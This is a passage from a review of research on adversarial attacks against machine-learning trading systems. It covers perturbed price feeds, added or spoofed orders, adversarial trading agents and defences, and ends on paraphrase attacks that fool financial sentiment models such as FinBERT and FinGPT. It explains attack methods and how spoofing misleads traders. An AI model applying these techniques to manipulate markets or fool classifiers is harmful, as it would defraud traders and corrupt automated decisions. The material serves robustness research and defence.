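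C&W is normally the stronger method. Its lower success rate probably reflects the researchers' choice to save computing time by stopping the search after 100 iterations and using a high learning rate. The gap widened when the attacker tried to force the action to which the network assigned the lowest value. With an attempt at every step, FGSM succeeded about half the time and C&W only 3% of the time. A developer who had tested the trader only with this version of C&W would have overestimated its resistance to attack.

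The TensorTrade agent was much harder to mislead. Here an untargeted attack counted as successful only if it changed the type of action, for example from buying to selling or waiting. With an attempt at every step, FGSM succeeded in 6 of 242 attempts and C&W in 6 of 246. In the targeted tests, neither method produced the exact action the attacker had chosen. Most attempts produced an action of the intended type, but the agent has only three types of action and may often have picked that type without the attack.

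Faghan and colleagues report damage to both total reward and net worth, but their plots show that the two measures can differ widely. Under the untargeted C&W attack, the attacked agent fell more than 100 million points behind the unattacked agent in total reward but stayed within about 60 dollars of it in net worth. The reward uses a Sharpe ratio with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The huge totals probably come from steps at which returns hardly varied, leaving the denominator close to that constant. Net worth is the better measure here, and in the targeted tests the attacked agent's fell as much as roughly 2,000 dollars behind.

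The researchers also tested an attack that delays observations and requires no gradient. Consecutive observations are usually similar, so a delayed one does not stand out. They found that a one-step delay was enough to hurt performance significantly.

Professional firms may be sensitive to much shorter delays. In *Options Panelists*, an undated report in the trade publication WatersTechnology, the consultant Daniel Romanelli describes an automated equities firm that intruders slowed by milliseconds, on and off for three months, while somebody traded against it. He adds that firms with this problem usually consult their developers before their security staff. The story is unconfirmed, but it shows why a delay could be mistaken for a software fault.

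An attacker who wants to avoid notice must choose when to interfere, because some steps contribute much more to an agent's return than others. Chen and colleagues (2021) studied long-run attacks that alter only a few of a portfolio agent's steps.

### Orders added to a recorded book

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, considered an attacker who places orders, which the exchange then shows to everyone. The attacker does not control the data feed, and money limits the attack.

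Their models condense the ten best bids and ten best asks into a size-weighted average price,

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the number of shares on offer or in demand at price $p_i$. Suppose the book holds 100,000 shares with an average price of 9.00 dollars. Another 400 shares at 9.10 would raise the average by about 0.04 cents. The models receive 6,000 such averages, covering one minute, and predict whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

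The researchers used Nasdaq data from September and October 2019 for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. For each stock, they trained a linear model, a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) and an LSTM. The models were right 34 to 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. They note that even profitable forecasters typically beat random guessing by only a few percentage points.

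An added order stays in the book until somebody trades with it, so it affects many later averages. The attack uses a simple market simulation that keeps each order until any trade occurs at its price, then treats it as filled. The simulation is differentiable, so the attacker can compute how each possible order would change the forecast. The attacker increases the model's loss step by step and stops when the forecast is wrong or the orders would need more than $100,000 in capital.

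For comparison, the researchers also added random orders worth over 2 million dollars. The results for the multilayer perceptron were:

| Share | Accuracy without attack | Change with random orders | Change with computed orders | Average capital for computed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | −3.4 points | −29.3 points | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | −3.2 points | −27.0 points | $23,853 |
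| Nvidia | 35.7% | −1.3 points | −8.1 points | $49,556 |

The computed orders for Ford and General Electric made up only 0.4 percent of the shares in the book. Few of these orders filled, so the attacker's average loss was under a dollar. Nvidia was harder to attack because it cost about 180 dollars a share, against 9 for Ford, and had about a fifth of the trading volume. Orders come in whole shares, so the attacker often could not adjust the Nvidia orders finely enough.

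Accuracy on Ford stock fell to about 7 percent, far worse than guessing. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can achieve this only by knowing the right answer. Their attacker knows how the price will move, sees the whole minute before placing the first order, and has the model's parameters. They call this combination entirely unrealistic and treat the experiment as a way to find a model's weaknesses before deployment.

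A more realistic test used one fixed sequence of orders, designed on past data to produce a chosen forecast and then added to unseen data. The sequence succeeded when it changed a correct forecast to the chosen one. For Ford, a sequence built on the multilayer perceptron succeeded 36% of the time against that model, 12% against the linear model and 40% against the LSTM. A sequence built on the linear model succeeded 31% of the time against the LSTM but only 9.5% against the linear model itself. These sequences amounted to about 1% of the shares in the book.

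The LSTM had seemed fairly robust in the earlier test, where computed orders lowered its accuracy on Ford by about 15 points. The transfer results suggest that it seemed robust only because its gradients were uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. A model can look secure under a direct gradient attack and still be the easiest to fool with a perturbation computed on another model.

On a set of 341 inputs that the model had classified correctly, an unrestricted sequence fooled it 157 times and amounted to 3.8 percent of the book. Adding a penalty on size during optimisation reduced the sequence to 0.9 percent of the book, and it still fooled the model 123 times. The researchers noticed that some of the computed patterns resembled spoofing, the illegal practice of placing orders to fake supply or demand, often with the intention of cancelling them.

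Nehemya and colleagues argued that Goldblum's method would work only for thinly traded shares, because a real order book can change completely before the attacker's orders arrive. But in Goldblum's experiments, Nvidia was difficult to attack because it was thinly traded and had a high share price. The order books of busy shares may be easier to perturb by small amounts but harder to perturb before they change. Experiments on recorded books cannot show which effect matters more, because they assume that the attacker's orders arrive instantly.

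### One perturbation for many inputs

Nehemya and colleagues designed their universal perturbation to make the victim model forecast a rise. They computed it from 120 past windows of 25 one-minute bars, taken from three trading days in January 2018, with equal numbers of rises and falls. Including rises matters because the perturbation should not change a forecast that is already a rise.

The computation starts with a perturbation $v$ of zero and goes through the windows in batches $X_B$. If the model forecasts a rise for too few windows in a batch, an iterative gradient method looks for the smallest addition $r$ that fixes this:

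$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TFR}\left(f(X_B + v + r), y\right) \ge \delta.$$

The targeted fooling rate (TFR) is the share of windows that receive the target label $y$, and $\delta$ is the share the attacker requires. The algorithm adds $r$ to $v$ and, if $v$ then exceeds the permitted size $\epsilon$, scales it back to $\epsilon$. It repeats this until the TFR across all 120 windows reaches $\delta$, or stops after a set number of rounds. Scaling back can undo part of the progress on earlier batches, which is one reason for repeated passes.

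The researchers tested the result on six later weeks, with 100 windows before a price rise and 100 before a fall in each week. They chose five shares in each of three price ranges:

| Average share price | Average change to closing price | Forecasts of a rise under attack | Forecasts changed by the attack | Forecasts changed by random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $0.266 | 91.35% | 41.41% | 15.64% |
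| $545 | $0.152 | 89.55% | 39.58% | 15.96% |
| $141 | $0.036 | 93.93% | 43.93% | 18.08% |

The success rate of 90 to 94 percent includes windows for which the model would have forecast a rise anyway. Subtracting the percentage of changed forecasts from the success rate leaves almost exactly 50 percent in each row, so the models probably forecast a rise about half the time without the attack. If so, the perturbation changed roughly 79 to 88 percent of the other forecasts to a rise. The last two columns must count changed forecasts, not misclassified inputs as the paper describes them, because the figures for random noise are well below the models' ordinary error rate of about 33 percent.

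Random noise changed about one forecast in six, which shows that many forecasts were close calls. Unlike an attacker, whose advantage is being able to choose the direction, the noise changed forecasts both ways and moved the share of forecast rises by no more than 2 percentage points on average.

Half the test windows preceded a rise, so a model that always forecast a rise would be right half the time. The attacked model had been right about 67 percent of the time, and the attack removes most of its advantage over that baseline. Nehemya and colleagues measured forecasts but did not simulate the resulting trades, so the cost to the trader is unknown.

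The perturbation became less effective over time. It was least effective in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times. The researchers suggest that a perturbation computed from normal data was less able to make a model forecast a rise after such falls. An attacker would probably have to recompute the perturbation when market conditions change.

For the black-box test, they built perturbations on each of three networks and used them against the other two. One network had only dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The second used convolution, which applies the same small filter along the series, and the third was an LSTM. The entries give the percentage of windows for which the victim forecast a rise:

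| Built on | IBM, dense | IBM, convolutional | IBM, LSTM | Apple, dense | Apple, convolutional | Apple, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | 95.04 | 95.00 | – | 93.70 | 93.66 |
| Convolutional | 94.45 | – | 94.75 | 93.16 | – | 93.41 |
| LSTM | 94.25 | 95.00 | – | 93.95 | 94.62 | – |

The attack was almost as effective when transferred between the three networks, but they had all learned from the same data, and the same code computed their input features. Nehemya and colleagues think this shared code explains the result. Such sharing is realistic among traders who run the same open-source bot, as the researchers warn inexperienced traders may do. Goldblum and colleagues also gave all their models the same inputs, so neither study tested transfer to a firm with its own features and forecast period.

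A perturbation that covers a whole window is also difficult to apply in practice. Every minute, the window moves along by one bar, and each old bar then needs the change meant for the position before it. An attacker could target a single decision by altering 25 bars as they arrive. To control every decision, the attacker would have to keep revising bars the trader has already received, and a trader that stores its data would have two versions of the same minute. This problem does not arise in the tests because the researchers sampled the windows separately.

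### A change to one day's data

In *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025) studied a much weaker attacker, who can intercept the data feed but has no access to the model and so cannot calculate the best time or size for a change. The attacker uses an ephemeral perturbation, a small change to the data for a single time unit that is meant to look like a transmission error between the broker and the trader.

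Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026), in *SAMLAF*, summarise an experiment on a trader that used an LSTM to forecast next-day prices for 38 shares. Without interference, the trader gained 25 percent over a two-year simulation. The researchers then tried changing the data on each day of the simulation and followed the trader's account to the end. In one case they altered one share's data on a single day, by three different amounts. The LSTM's forecasts hardly changed, but one trading decision did, which changed later decisions and left the trader with a smaller profit.

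More than 60 percent of the perturbations lowered the final return compared with the undisturbed run. This is a modest excess, since about half would do so if a small disturbance were as likely to help a trader as to hurt it. Apruzzese and Rizvani acknowledge that a wrong decision one day can lead to higher profits later. An attacker with these limits could therefore reduce a trader's returns, but not reliably.

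They also criticise earlier research for using unrealistic threat models, not publishing code and measuring errors in the model instead of losses in the whole trading system. Their own results support the last criticism, because an almost invisible change in the forecast had a lasting effect on the account. The TensorTrade results also support it, but there total reward overstated the financial damage, collapsing under an attack that barely affected net worth.

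The 2025 study, which used a different trader and a weaker attacker, supports the earlier finding that tiny changes to prices can alter a trader's decisions. It does not confirm the near-total control that Nehemya and colleagues achieved, because it did not attempt the computed perturbation across a whole window on which that result depends. Rizvani and colleagues have since moved from altering prices to altering headlines.

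### What a replay cannot show

In a replay, prices follow the record regardless of what anyone trades. A deceived trader's purchase does not raise the price, so the experiment leaves out part of the trader's loss and any profit the attacker might make by trading first. This omission matters a great deal for a large order, but little for one share in a liquid market. A replay also cannot test the suggestion by Nehemya and colleagues that a corrupt broker could set off a chain reaction among traders.

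Leaving out other traders' reactions is a more serious problem when the attacker adds orders. In Goldblum's experiment, the other traders in the recording behave as if the new orders weren't there. In a real market, some would cancel their own orders and others would trade against the attacker, whose average loss might then be well over a dollar. Ataiefard and Hemmati later studied an adversary that trades in the same market as its victim.

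Researchers who experiment with altered feeds assume that the attacker already controls the feed. An attacker with that control might have simpler options, such as delaying the data or sending a plainly false price at a critical moment. A small computed perturbation is worth the effort mainly for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed for a long time.

### Defences and their cost

Nehemya and colleagues tested two kinds of defence and gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. The defender knew the exact perturbation, the data used to compute it and the share of altered inputs, and the attacker could not adapt.

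As one defence, the researchers trained two detectors to separate altered windows from genuine ones, using data in which 10 percent of the windows were altered. A nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each window with the most similar known examples, failed to find the altered ones. A neural network found more but raised many false alarms, and both detectors got worse over the following weeks. The researchers suggest that detection requires learning what normal market behaviour looks like, which is nearly as hard as forecasting the market.

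False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of altered windows and wrongly flags 20 percent of genuine ones. If 10 percent of windows are altered, about 31 percent of its alarms are correct. If one window in a thousand is altered, only about 0.4 percent of its alarms are correct. A trader that stopped for every alarm would then miss about a fifth of all windows for almost no benefit.

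The other defence was adversarial retraining, in which the developer adds perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data. When these made up 40 percent of the retraining data, the attacker's success rate fell from over 90 percent to around 70, and the model's accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70 percent to a little under 60. Measured from 50 percent, the defence roughly halved both the attacker's control and the trader's edge. Few traders would accept lower accuracy every day to guard against an attack that may never come, and Nehemya and colleagues judged the method unsuitable for trading.

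*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning in Portfolio Management* (Liang, 2018) reports a more encouraging result for adversarial training, in which a portfolio agent trained this way outperformed a benchmark that keeps equal amounts in every asset. The two results don't contradict each other, because Liang compared investment returns, and beating a simple benchmark does not establish that the agent would resist an attacker.

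A model that forecasts better can also be more vulnerable to attack. In Goldblum's tests on Ford and General Electric, the multilayer perceptron was slightly more accurate than the linear model but lost far more accuracy under attack. For Ford, the perceptron led by about 2 percentage points without an attack. Under attack, it was right about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for the linear model.

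Comparing feeds from several brokers could expose a false price from one of them, and it doesn't reduce accuracy because the model stays the same. Nehemya and colleagues point out that extra feeds cost money and that honest feeds also differ because of technical errors and timing. A difference of a few cents in one minute would therefore prove little. But a reusable perturbation adds the same pattern every time, so averaging the differences over many windows could make it stand out from the random errors. Regulators could make the same comparison later, with data from many brokers and without the time pressure of live trading.

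## Experiments in simulated markets where the attacker trades

A recorded order book cannot react to new orders, so researchers who study an attacker that trades usually simulate the whole market. They train one agent to trade for profit and a second agent to make the first lose money. The second agent follows an adversarial policy, which changes what the victim observes only by acting in the environment they share, in this case by placing orders.

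The idea comes from simulated contests between humanoid robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents that reliably beat their victims, although the opponents' movements looked random and uncoordinated. The victims had learned by playing against copies of themselves, which was meant to make them robust to any opponent. The attack worked better when the victim's observations had many dimensions.

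If the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and use a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with a reward that rises when the victim does badly. A market is harder to attack than a two-player contest because many other traders also change the order book and each order can cost the attacker money.

### A market that reacts

Ataiefard and Hemmati ran their attack in ABIDES, an open-source market simulator described by Byrd and Hybinette (2019). In ABIDES, an exchange agent handles orders from up to tens of thousands of trading agents, which communicate with it through messages modelled on Nasdaq's. Each connection can have its own delay. The simulator processes queued messages and wake-up calls one by one in time order, skipping periods in which nothing happens.

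The simulated share has a fundamental value that tends to return to an average but sometimes receives a large shock. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes the built-in traders, which include "zero intelligence" agents, which bid at random distances from their own valuation, and agents that learn from the order book which prices are likely to succeed.

Suppose the best bid is $100.28, the best ask is $100.30, and an attacker offers 5,000 shares at $100.31. In a replay, the next recorded order arrives regardless. In a simulation, a trader who takes the offer as a sign of excess supply may lower its own ask to $100.29, and another may buy some of the attacker's shares, so the victim and the attacker both face a different order book at the next step. These reactions are only as realistic as the rules the other traders follow. ABIDES can run the same strategy in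 both kinds of test, and *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) used it to compare them.

### Training an adversary against one trader

Ataiefard and Hemmati attacked three trading agents. The baseline agent had one neural network with two outputs, one for choosing actions and one for estimating their value. The ensemble agent chose among three learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDPG) according to their performance. The third agent, from an industrial partner, resembled the ensemble but had confidential improvements.

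Each agent traded in three market configurations supplied by the developers of ABIDES. Each configuration had one market maker, which continuously offers to buy and sell, and a different number of background traders, such as noise traders and momentum traders. An episode was one trading day, from 9:30 to 16:00, and the agents could act every 20 milliseconds. The researchers ran at least 50 episodes for each of the nine combinations of agent and market.

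They trained the victim first and then the adversary, using four days of market data. At each step, the adversary received the victim's 45 inputs, its output and its profit, and decided whether to place an order. The simulator then updated the book, and the researchers compared the victim's output before and after the update. The adversary's reward was

$$R = (\text{Balance} + P - \hat P)\,\alpha + \left|\pi(a|S) - \pi(\hat a|\hat S)\right|.$$

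Balance is the adversary's available cash, so money spent on shares lowers the reward. $P$ is the value of a portfolio before the adversary acts, and $\hat P$ is its value afterwards. The definition leaves unclear whose portfolio this is. The victim's fits the researchers' explanation better, because the printed formula would then reward the victim's losses. If it is the adversary's own, the formula rewards the adversary when its shares lose value, which contradicts the stated aim of maximising its returns. The factor $\alpha$ scales the money terms so that they don't outweigh the last term.

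In the last term, $\pi(a|S)$ and $\pi(\hat a|\hat S)$ are the probabilities the victim gave to its chosen action before and after the adversary's order. The term is 0.3 if the victim goes from buying with probability 0.9 to buying with probability 0.6, even though it still buys, and zero if it goes from buying with probability 0.6 to selling with probability 0.6. The average relative change in the chosen action's probability ranged from 16 to 47 percent across the nine combinations, but these figures do not measure the share of decisions that changed.

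### What the headline percentages measure

The attack turned the mean reward per step, averaged over the nine combinations, from 0.623 to −0.711. The results for each victim, averaged over the three markets, were:

| Victim | Mean reward without attack | Mean reward under attack | Reduction in cumulative return | Average reduction per step | Adversary's loss, as share of its budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
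| Baseline | 0.397 | −0.908 | 87.9% | 139.4% | 16.7% |
| Ensemble | 0.679 | −0.619 | 74.5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Industrial | 0.792 | −0.606 | 66.8% | 85.5% | 40.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 139.4, 93.7 and 85.5 percent as the reductions in the victims' potential profits. These figures are averages of the percentage reduction at each step, which can be far from the reduction in total profit. Suppose a trader would earn 1 cent in one step and 100 cents in the next, but under attack it loses 2 cents and then earns 90. The reductions are 300 and 10 percent, which average 155 percent, while total profit falls by only 13 percent. If the trader would have lost money at a step without the attack, a larger loss counts as a negative reduction. The reduction in cumulative return is a better measure of the damage.

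The abstract also claims that the adversary consumed 427.77 percent less budget than the baseline victim. This number comes from dividing 87.94 by 16.66 and subtracting one, but 87.94 is a percentage of the profit the victim would have made, while 16.66 is a percentage of the adversary's starting budget. The two agents started with equal budgets. If each had $10,000 and the victim would have earned $500 that day, the attack cost the victim about $440 and the adversary $1,666. The victim would lose more money than the adversary only if it would have earned more than about 19 percent of its budget that day without the attack. For the industrial agent as victim, the threshold is 60 percent.

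The rewards and returns also conflict. For the baseline and ensemble agents, the reward at each step is the change in the portfolio's value, so a day's rewards should add up to the day's profit. A negative mean reward should then mean a losing day, and so a reduction in cumulative return of more than 100 percent. Yet the ensemble agent's cumulative return fell by at most 78 percent, which leaves it with a profit. Ataiefard and Hemmati do not explain the difference, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

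Between 10 and 18 percent of the victims' losses came from trading directly with the adversary. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the adversary worked mainly by making the order book unlike those the victim had seen in training. That is plausible, but the adversary's orders could also have moved the share price against the victim's existing holdings without changing any of the victim's decisions. In one market, the industrial agent's output changed by only 16 percent on average while its mean reward fell from 0.919 to −1.094. A control run with random orders of the same total size, like the one Goldblum and colleagues used, would have helped separate the two effects.

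### What the adversary has to know

Public trades don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate the adversary's reward. Exchanges don't publish the victim's cash and shareholdings either, and even linking trades to a trader usually requires special access. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of manipulation on the Korea Exchange that relied on a custom data set with identified accounts. In the simulation, every order is labeled with the agent that placed it.

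An attacker who trained against an imitation of the victim would still need live inputs that resemble those from training. Ataiefard and Hemmati do not report testing an adversary on any victim other than the one it trained against.

### Deceiving every trader who reads the book

Spoofing, in which a trader places large orders intending to cancel them, requires much less knowledge. A spoofer only needs to expect that some traders treat the order book as evidence of supply and demand. Wang and Wellman modelled spoofing in an early paper, *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, and Wang and colleagues later extended the model under the same main title.

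Their simulated market contains zero-intelligence traders, which form prices without learning from other traders' orders, and heuristic belief learning (HBL) traders, which use recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid or ask will succeed. An HBL buyer estimates the chance for a bid at price $p$ as

$$f(p) = \frac{T(p) + A(p)}{T(p) + A(p) + R(p)},$$

where $T$ counts successful bids at or below $p$, $A$ counts asks at or below $p$, and $R$ counts rejected bids at or above $p$. The buyer chooses the price that maximises this chance times its gain from the purchase.

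Suppose a buyer values a unit at 110 and considers bidding 99 or 101. For a price of 99, its memory contains 8 favourable orders and 2 rejected bids. For 101, it contains 10 favourable orders and 1 rejected bid. The expected gains are $11 \times 0.8 = 8.8$ and $9 \times 0.91 \approx 8.2$, so it bids 99. A spoofer now places a buy order for 200 units at 100. Once this order has gone unfilled for long enough, it counts as 200 rejected bids. The estimated chance that a bid of 99 will succeed falls to 8 in 210, or about 4 percent, while the estimate for 101 stays the same, so the buyer bids 101.

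The spoofer keeps its order one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid. Other traders' orders are for single units, so a sell order trades with the best bid first. The model assumes that the spoofer can always move its order before anyone trades with it. A real spoofer could be too slow and end up buying the shares.

Traders could protect themselves by ignoring the order book, but they would lose useful information. To see which they would choose, Wang and colleagues simulated many mixtures of strategies and looked for equilibria, in which no trader would gain by switching. Without spoofing, HBL traders appeared in equilibrium in a range of markets and improved price accuracy and the total gains from trade. With spoofing, fewer traders chose HBL, though some still did, and total gains fell. Wang and colleagues also proposed two defenses: hiding the price levels nearest the best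 quotes, which makes a spoofer's order harder to place, and having HBL traders ignore the levels where spoof orders are likely.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a market with 500 zero-intelligence agents, 500 agents that trade on their own valuations, and 10 fast agents that predict prices from the order book. Spoofing harmed the fast agents, and larger spoof orders harmed them more, up to a limit.

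Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, argue that trading algorithms can learn to manipulate an order book unintentionally, through sequences of orders that are individually harmless. They consider conditions on Nasdaq that favor this.

### How much depends on liquidity

A market is liquid if people can trade large quantities quickly and cheaply. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues varied liquidity by changing the prices at which a simulated market maker placed its orders. They compared nine markets, each with 12 zero-intelligence traders, 12 HBL traders, a market maker and a spoofer, and averaged the results over 40,000 simulations.

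Each spoofer placed a buy order for 200 units and tried to sell single units at the inflated price. A simple spoofer asked for one tick more than its estimate of the share's final value. A second used the fixed margin that had earned the most in trials, and a third set its margin by reinforcement learning. The best fixed margin was 140 ticks in the least liquid market and 10 in the most liquid. The market maker's asks undercut the spoofer's and gave HBL traders evidence that lower bids could succeed.

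All three spoofers made a profit in every market, but much less in liquid ones. The simple spoofer sold so cheaply that HBL traders generally gained despite being misled, except in the least liquid markets, where they roughly broke even. The other two spoofers usually made them lose. Zero-intelligence traders gained in every market because the misled HBL traders paid them higher prices. Speed mattered more in liquid markets. Arriving at the market about every 50 time steps instead of every 167 raised the spoofer's profit by 34.5 percent in the most liquid market and by 12.6 percent in the least liquid.

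Evidence from real markets provides mixed support for these results. Wang and colleagues report that spoofers in the Korean study usually chose volatile shares in smaller companies. But *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites another study in which spoofing was more common during periods of high activity. Busy periods may offer spoofers more traders to deceive, even when the order book is harder to move.

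Ataiefard and Hemmati used three market configurations but did not measure how the attack's effect changed with liquidity. Their adversary had only as much money as its victim, and nobody has shown that the same sum would change the ten best prices of a heavily traded share for long enough to matter. Their victims learned in the simulator, so an order book that is unfamiliar to them might be familiar to an agent trained on years of real data.

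The other simulated traders also follow preset rules, whereas real traders might adapt to the attack, or be misled by it and amplify it. The equilibrium analysis by Wang and colleagues partly addresses this, but its traders can choose only from a fixed list of strategies.

### Training a trader against an adversary

Adversarial training could make trading agents harder to mislead. Ataiefard and Hemmati left this for future work, but Spooner and Savani (2020) had already trained a market maker against an adversary in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. A market maker earns the spread, the difference between its buying and selling prices, and risks losing money when the price moves against its inventory. Instead of placing orders, the adversary sets three market conditions at each step: the price drift $b$, the rate $A$ at which other traders' orders arrive, and a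 parameter $k$ that determines how quickly trades become rarer as the maker's quotes move away from the current price.

If the maker bids $\delta^+$ below the price and asks $\delta^-$ above it, its expected gain per unit of time is

$$f = \lambda^+(\delta^+ + b) + \lambda^-(\delta^- - b) + bH, \qquad \lambda^\pm = A e^{-k\delta^\pm}.$$

Here $\lambda^+$ and $\lambda^-$ are the rates at which the market maker's bids and asks fill, and $H$ is its inventory. The adversary sees the inventory, so if the maker holds 10 units, the adversary can set the drift to −5, and the last term becomes −50. The maker learns to keep its inventory near zero to avoid this loss, even without an explicit penalty for holding shares.

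Spooner and Savani compared this training with training in one fixed market and in markets with random parameters. They divided average final wealth by its standard deviation, which they call a Sharpe ratio although it uses wealth instead of returns. In the fixed market, the results were:

| Training | Ratio without an inventory penalty | Best ratio with an inventory penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 5.57 | 9.36 |
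| Random markets | 5.65 | 9.54 |
| Adversary | 9.78 | 9.85 |

Without a penalty, the adversary nearly doubled the ratio and reduced average wealth by only about 3 percent. But a well-chosen penalty achieved most of the same improvement in the other two settings. Nearly all of the adversary's benefit came from the drift. When the adversary controlled only $A$ or only $k$, the ratio was no better than after training in the fixed market.

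*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a similar method in markets where trades arrive in clusters and the market maker's own trades move the price. The adversary chose the market's parameters once per episode instead of at each step. Yang and Xu scored each agent by the average of its worst 10 percent of outcomes, and adversarial training beat random training in only 9 of 19 test markets.

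Yang and Xu's detailed results suggest that price drift explains the failures more simply than the clustered orders and other market features they cite. The adversarially trained agent did better than the randomly trained one in all six markets with an upward drift and worse in all five with a downward drift. The randomly trained agent ended about 1.5 units short on average, compared with 0.5 for the adversarially trained one, and a short position gains when prices fall. In the eight markets without drift, the randomly trained agent did better in five, mostly by small margins.

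Yang and Xu's agents were probably all undertrained. In the standard market, which has the same parameters as Spooner and Savani's, their best agent earned 27, while Spooner and Savani's agents earned between 59 and 67. Simply quoting at a distance of $1/k$ on both sides would earn about 69 on average, by the formula above. The best agent used an LSTM and trained against an adversary that controlled more parameters, and it beat random training in 18 of the 19 markets. Yang and Xu did not test an LSTM with random training, so the improvement could come from the LSTM's memory instead of the adversary.

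*Robust Market Making* (2025) extends adversarial training to a market maker that can decline to quote. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) reports that an agent trained alongside an adversarially trained one earned more under adversarial conditions than in a fixed market, although it had never encountered such conditions in training. The adversarially trained agent still did better. In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026), the adversary changes macroeconomic conditions, and the trader has to adapt without seeing the changes directly.

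*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) tested agents that hedge options on five American shares, in markets simulated from models of real prices. Joint adversarial training produced lower risk than two narrower adversarial methods in all ten combinations of share and training scheme, though the added benefit varied by share. Price falls were milder in the test period than in the training period, so the results do not show how the agents would cope with worse conditions than those they trained on.

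These adversaries mostly represent unfavourable markets. A trader that can handle a sudden price fall may still misread a false order, especially if, like Spooner and Savani's market maker, it never observed an order book in training. Training against an adversary that places orders would be a more direct defence, but it may not protect against a new adversary. Gleave and colleagues' robots learned to resist a particular opponent after being retrained against it, but the same attack method then found another opponent that beat them.

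## Tests of sentiment classifiers on reworded sentences

An attacker can target a news-driven trader by rewording the news, without altering prices or order books. To test for this weakness, researchers usually take a sentence that people have labelled positive, negative or neutral, reword it without changing its meaning, and check whether a sentiment classifier gives both versions the same label. These tests involve no trading, so they measure errors in the sentiment signal rather than financial losses.

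Many of the sentences come from the Financial PhraseBank, on which Araci fine-tuned FinBERT. Two other common sources are Twitter Financial News Sentiment, a set of about 9,500 labelled tweets, and SEntFiN, a set of financial headlines with sentiment labels for the companies and other entities they mention. In a related attack, Rizvani and colleagues added hidden text or look-alike characters to headlines without changing the visible wording. The attack in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) posts a tweet that quotes another with one word replaced.

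### Word lists

The simplest classifiers count words from a dictionary of good and bad terms. They are still in use. Aigner (2026), in *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine*, describes a live system that scores each headline partly by the formula

$$s = \frac{P - 1.2N - 0.4U - 0.3C}{|T| + 3},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Here $P$, $N$, $U$ and $C$ are the numbers of positive, negative, uncertain and legal terms in the headline, and $|T|$ is the number of different words.

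Suppose the lists contain only Aigner's example terms. The invented headline "Quarterly loss follows slump in demand" has six words, two of them negative, and scores $-2.4/9 \approx -0.27$. "The company ended the quarter in the red after orders dried up" means much the same but scores zero because it contains no listed word. "Profit growth stalls" is bad news but scores 0.33 because two of its three words are on the positive list.

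Aigner's system gives the word count a weight that depends on how many listed words the headline contains. If it contains none, the weight is zero and the system relies on its other signals. By default there is only one, which compares the headline with groups of earlier headlines that share its vocabulary and returns zero if no group is close enough. A thorough rewording could therefore weaken both signals.

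In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to attack dictionary methods. According to Nie and colleagues, GPT-3 replaced the negative words with synonyms. The abstract of the working-paper version reports a success rate close to 99 percent on negative PhraseBank sentences and describes context-aware models such as BERT as robust.

The result shows that FinBERT can detect bad news expressed in words a dictionary lacks. Replacing words is an obvious way to defeat a dictionary, but it doesn't search for weaknesses in FinBERT, so the result doesn't show how FinBERT would cope with an attacker who chose each rewording to fool it. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reports that FinBERT also outperformed GPT-3 at classifying sentiment in the same study when GPT-3 was given only a few labelled examples.

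### Paraphrases chosen to mislead one model

In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) attacked FinBERT directly, along with FinGPT, a larger language model fine-tuned for financial tasks. The method comes from Can Türetken's 2024 master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*. A revised version of the joint paper appeared in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2026, and the blogger tommijohnsen describes its steps and results in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*.

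GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes 25 paraphrases of each sentence. The attacker then compares embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text. Two texts with similar embeddings are similar as far as that model is concerned. Each paraphrase $x'$ of a sentence $x$ receives the score

$$r(x') = \frac{\text{similarity of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ according to GPT-4o}}{\text{similarity of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ according to the target}}.$$

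The attacker prefers paraphrases whose embeddings are very similar to the original sentence's in GPT-4o but much less similar in the target model. Each paraphrase's score is the first similarity divided by the second, so one with similarities of 0.96 and 0.92 scores 1.04, while one with 0.93 and 0.62 scores 1.5. GPT-4o checks that the sentiment has stayed the same, and the attacker tries only the three best candidates on the target. The method needs no human labels because it compares the target's output before and after the rewording.

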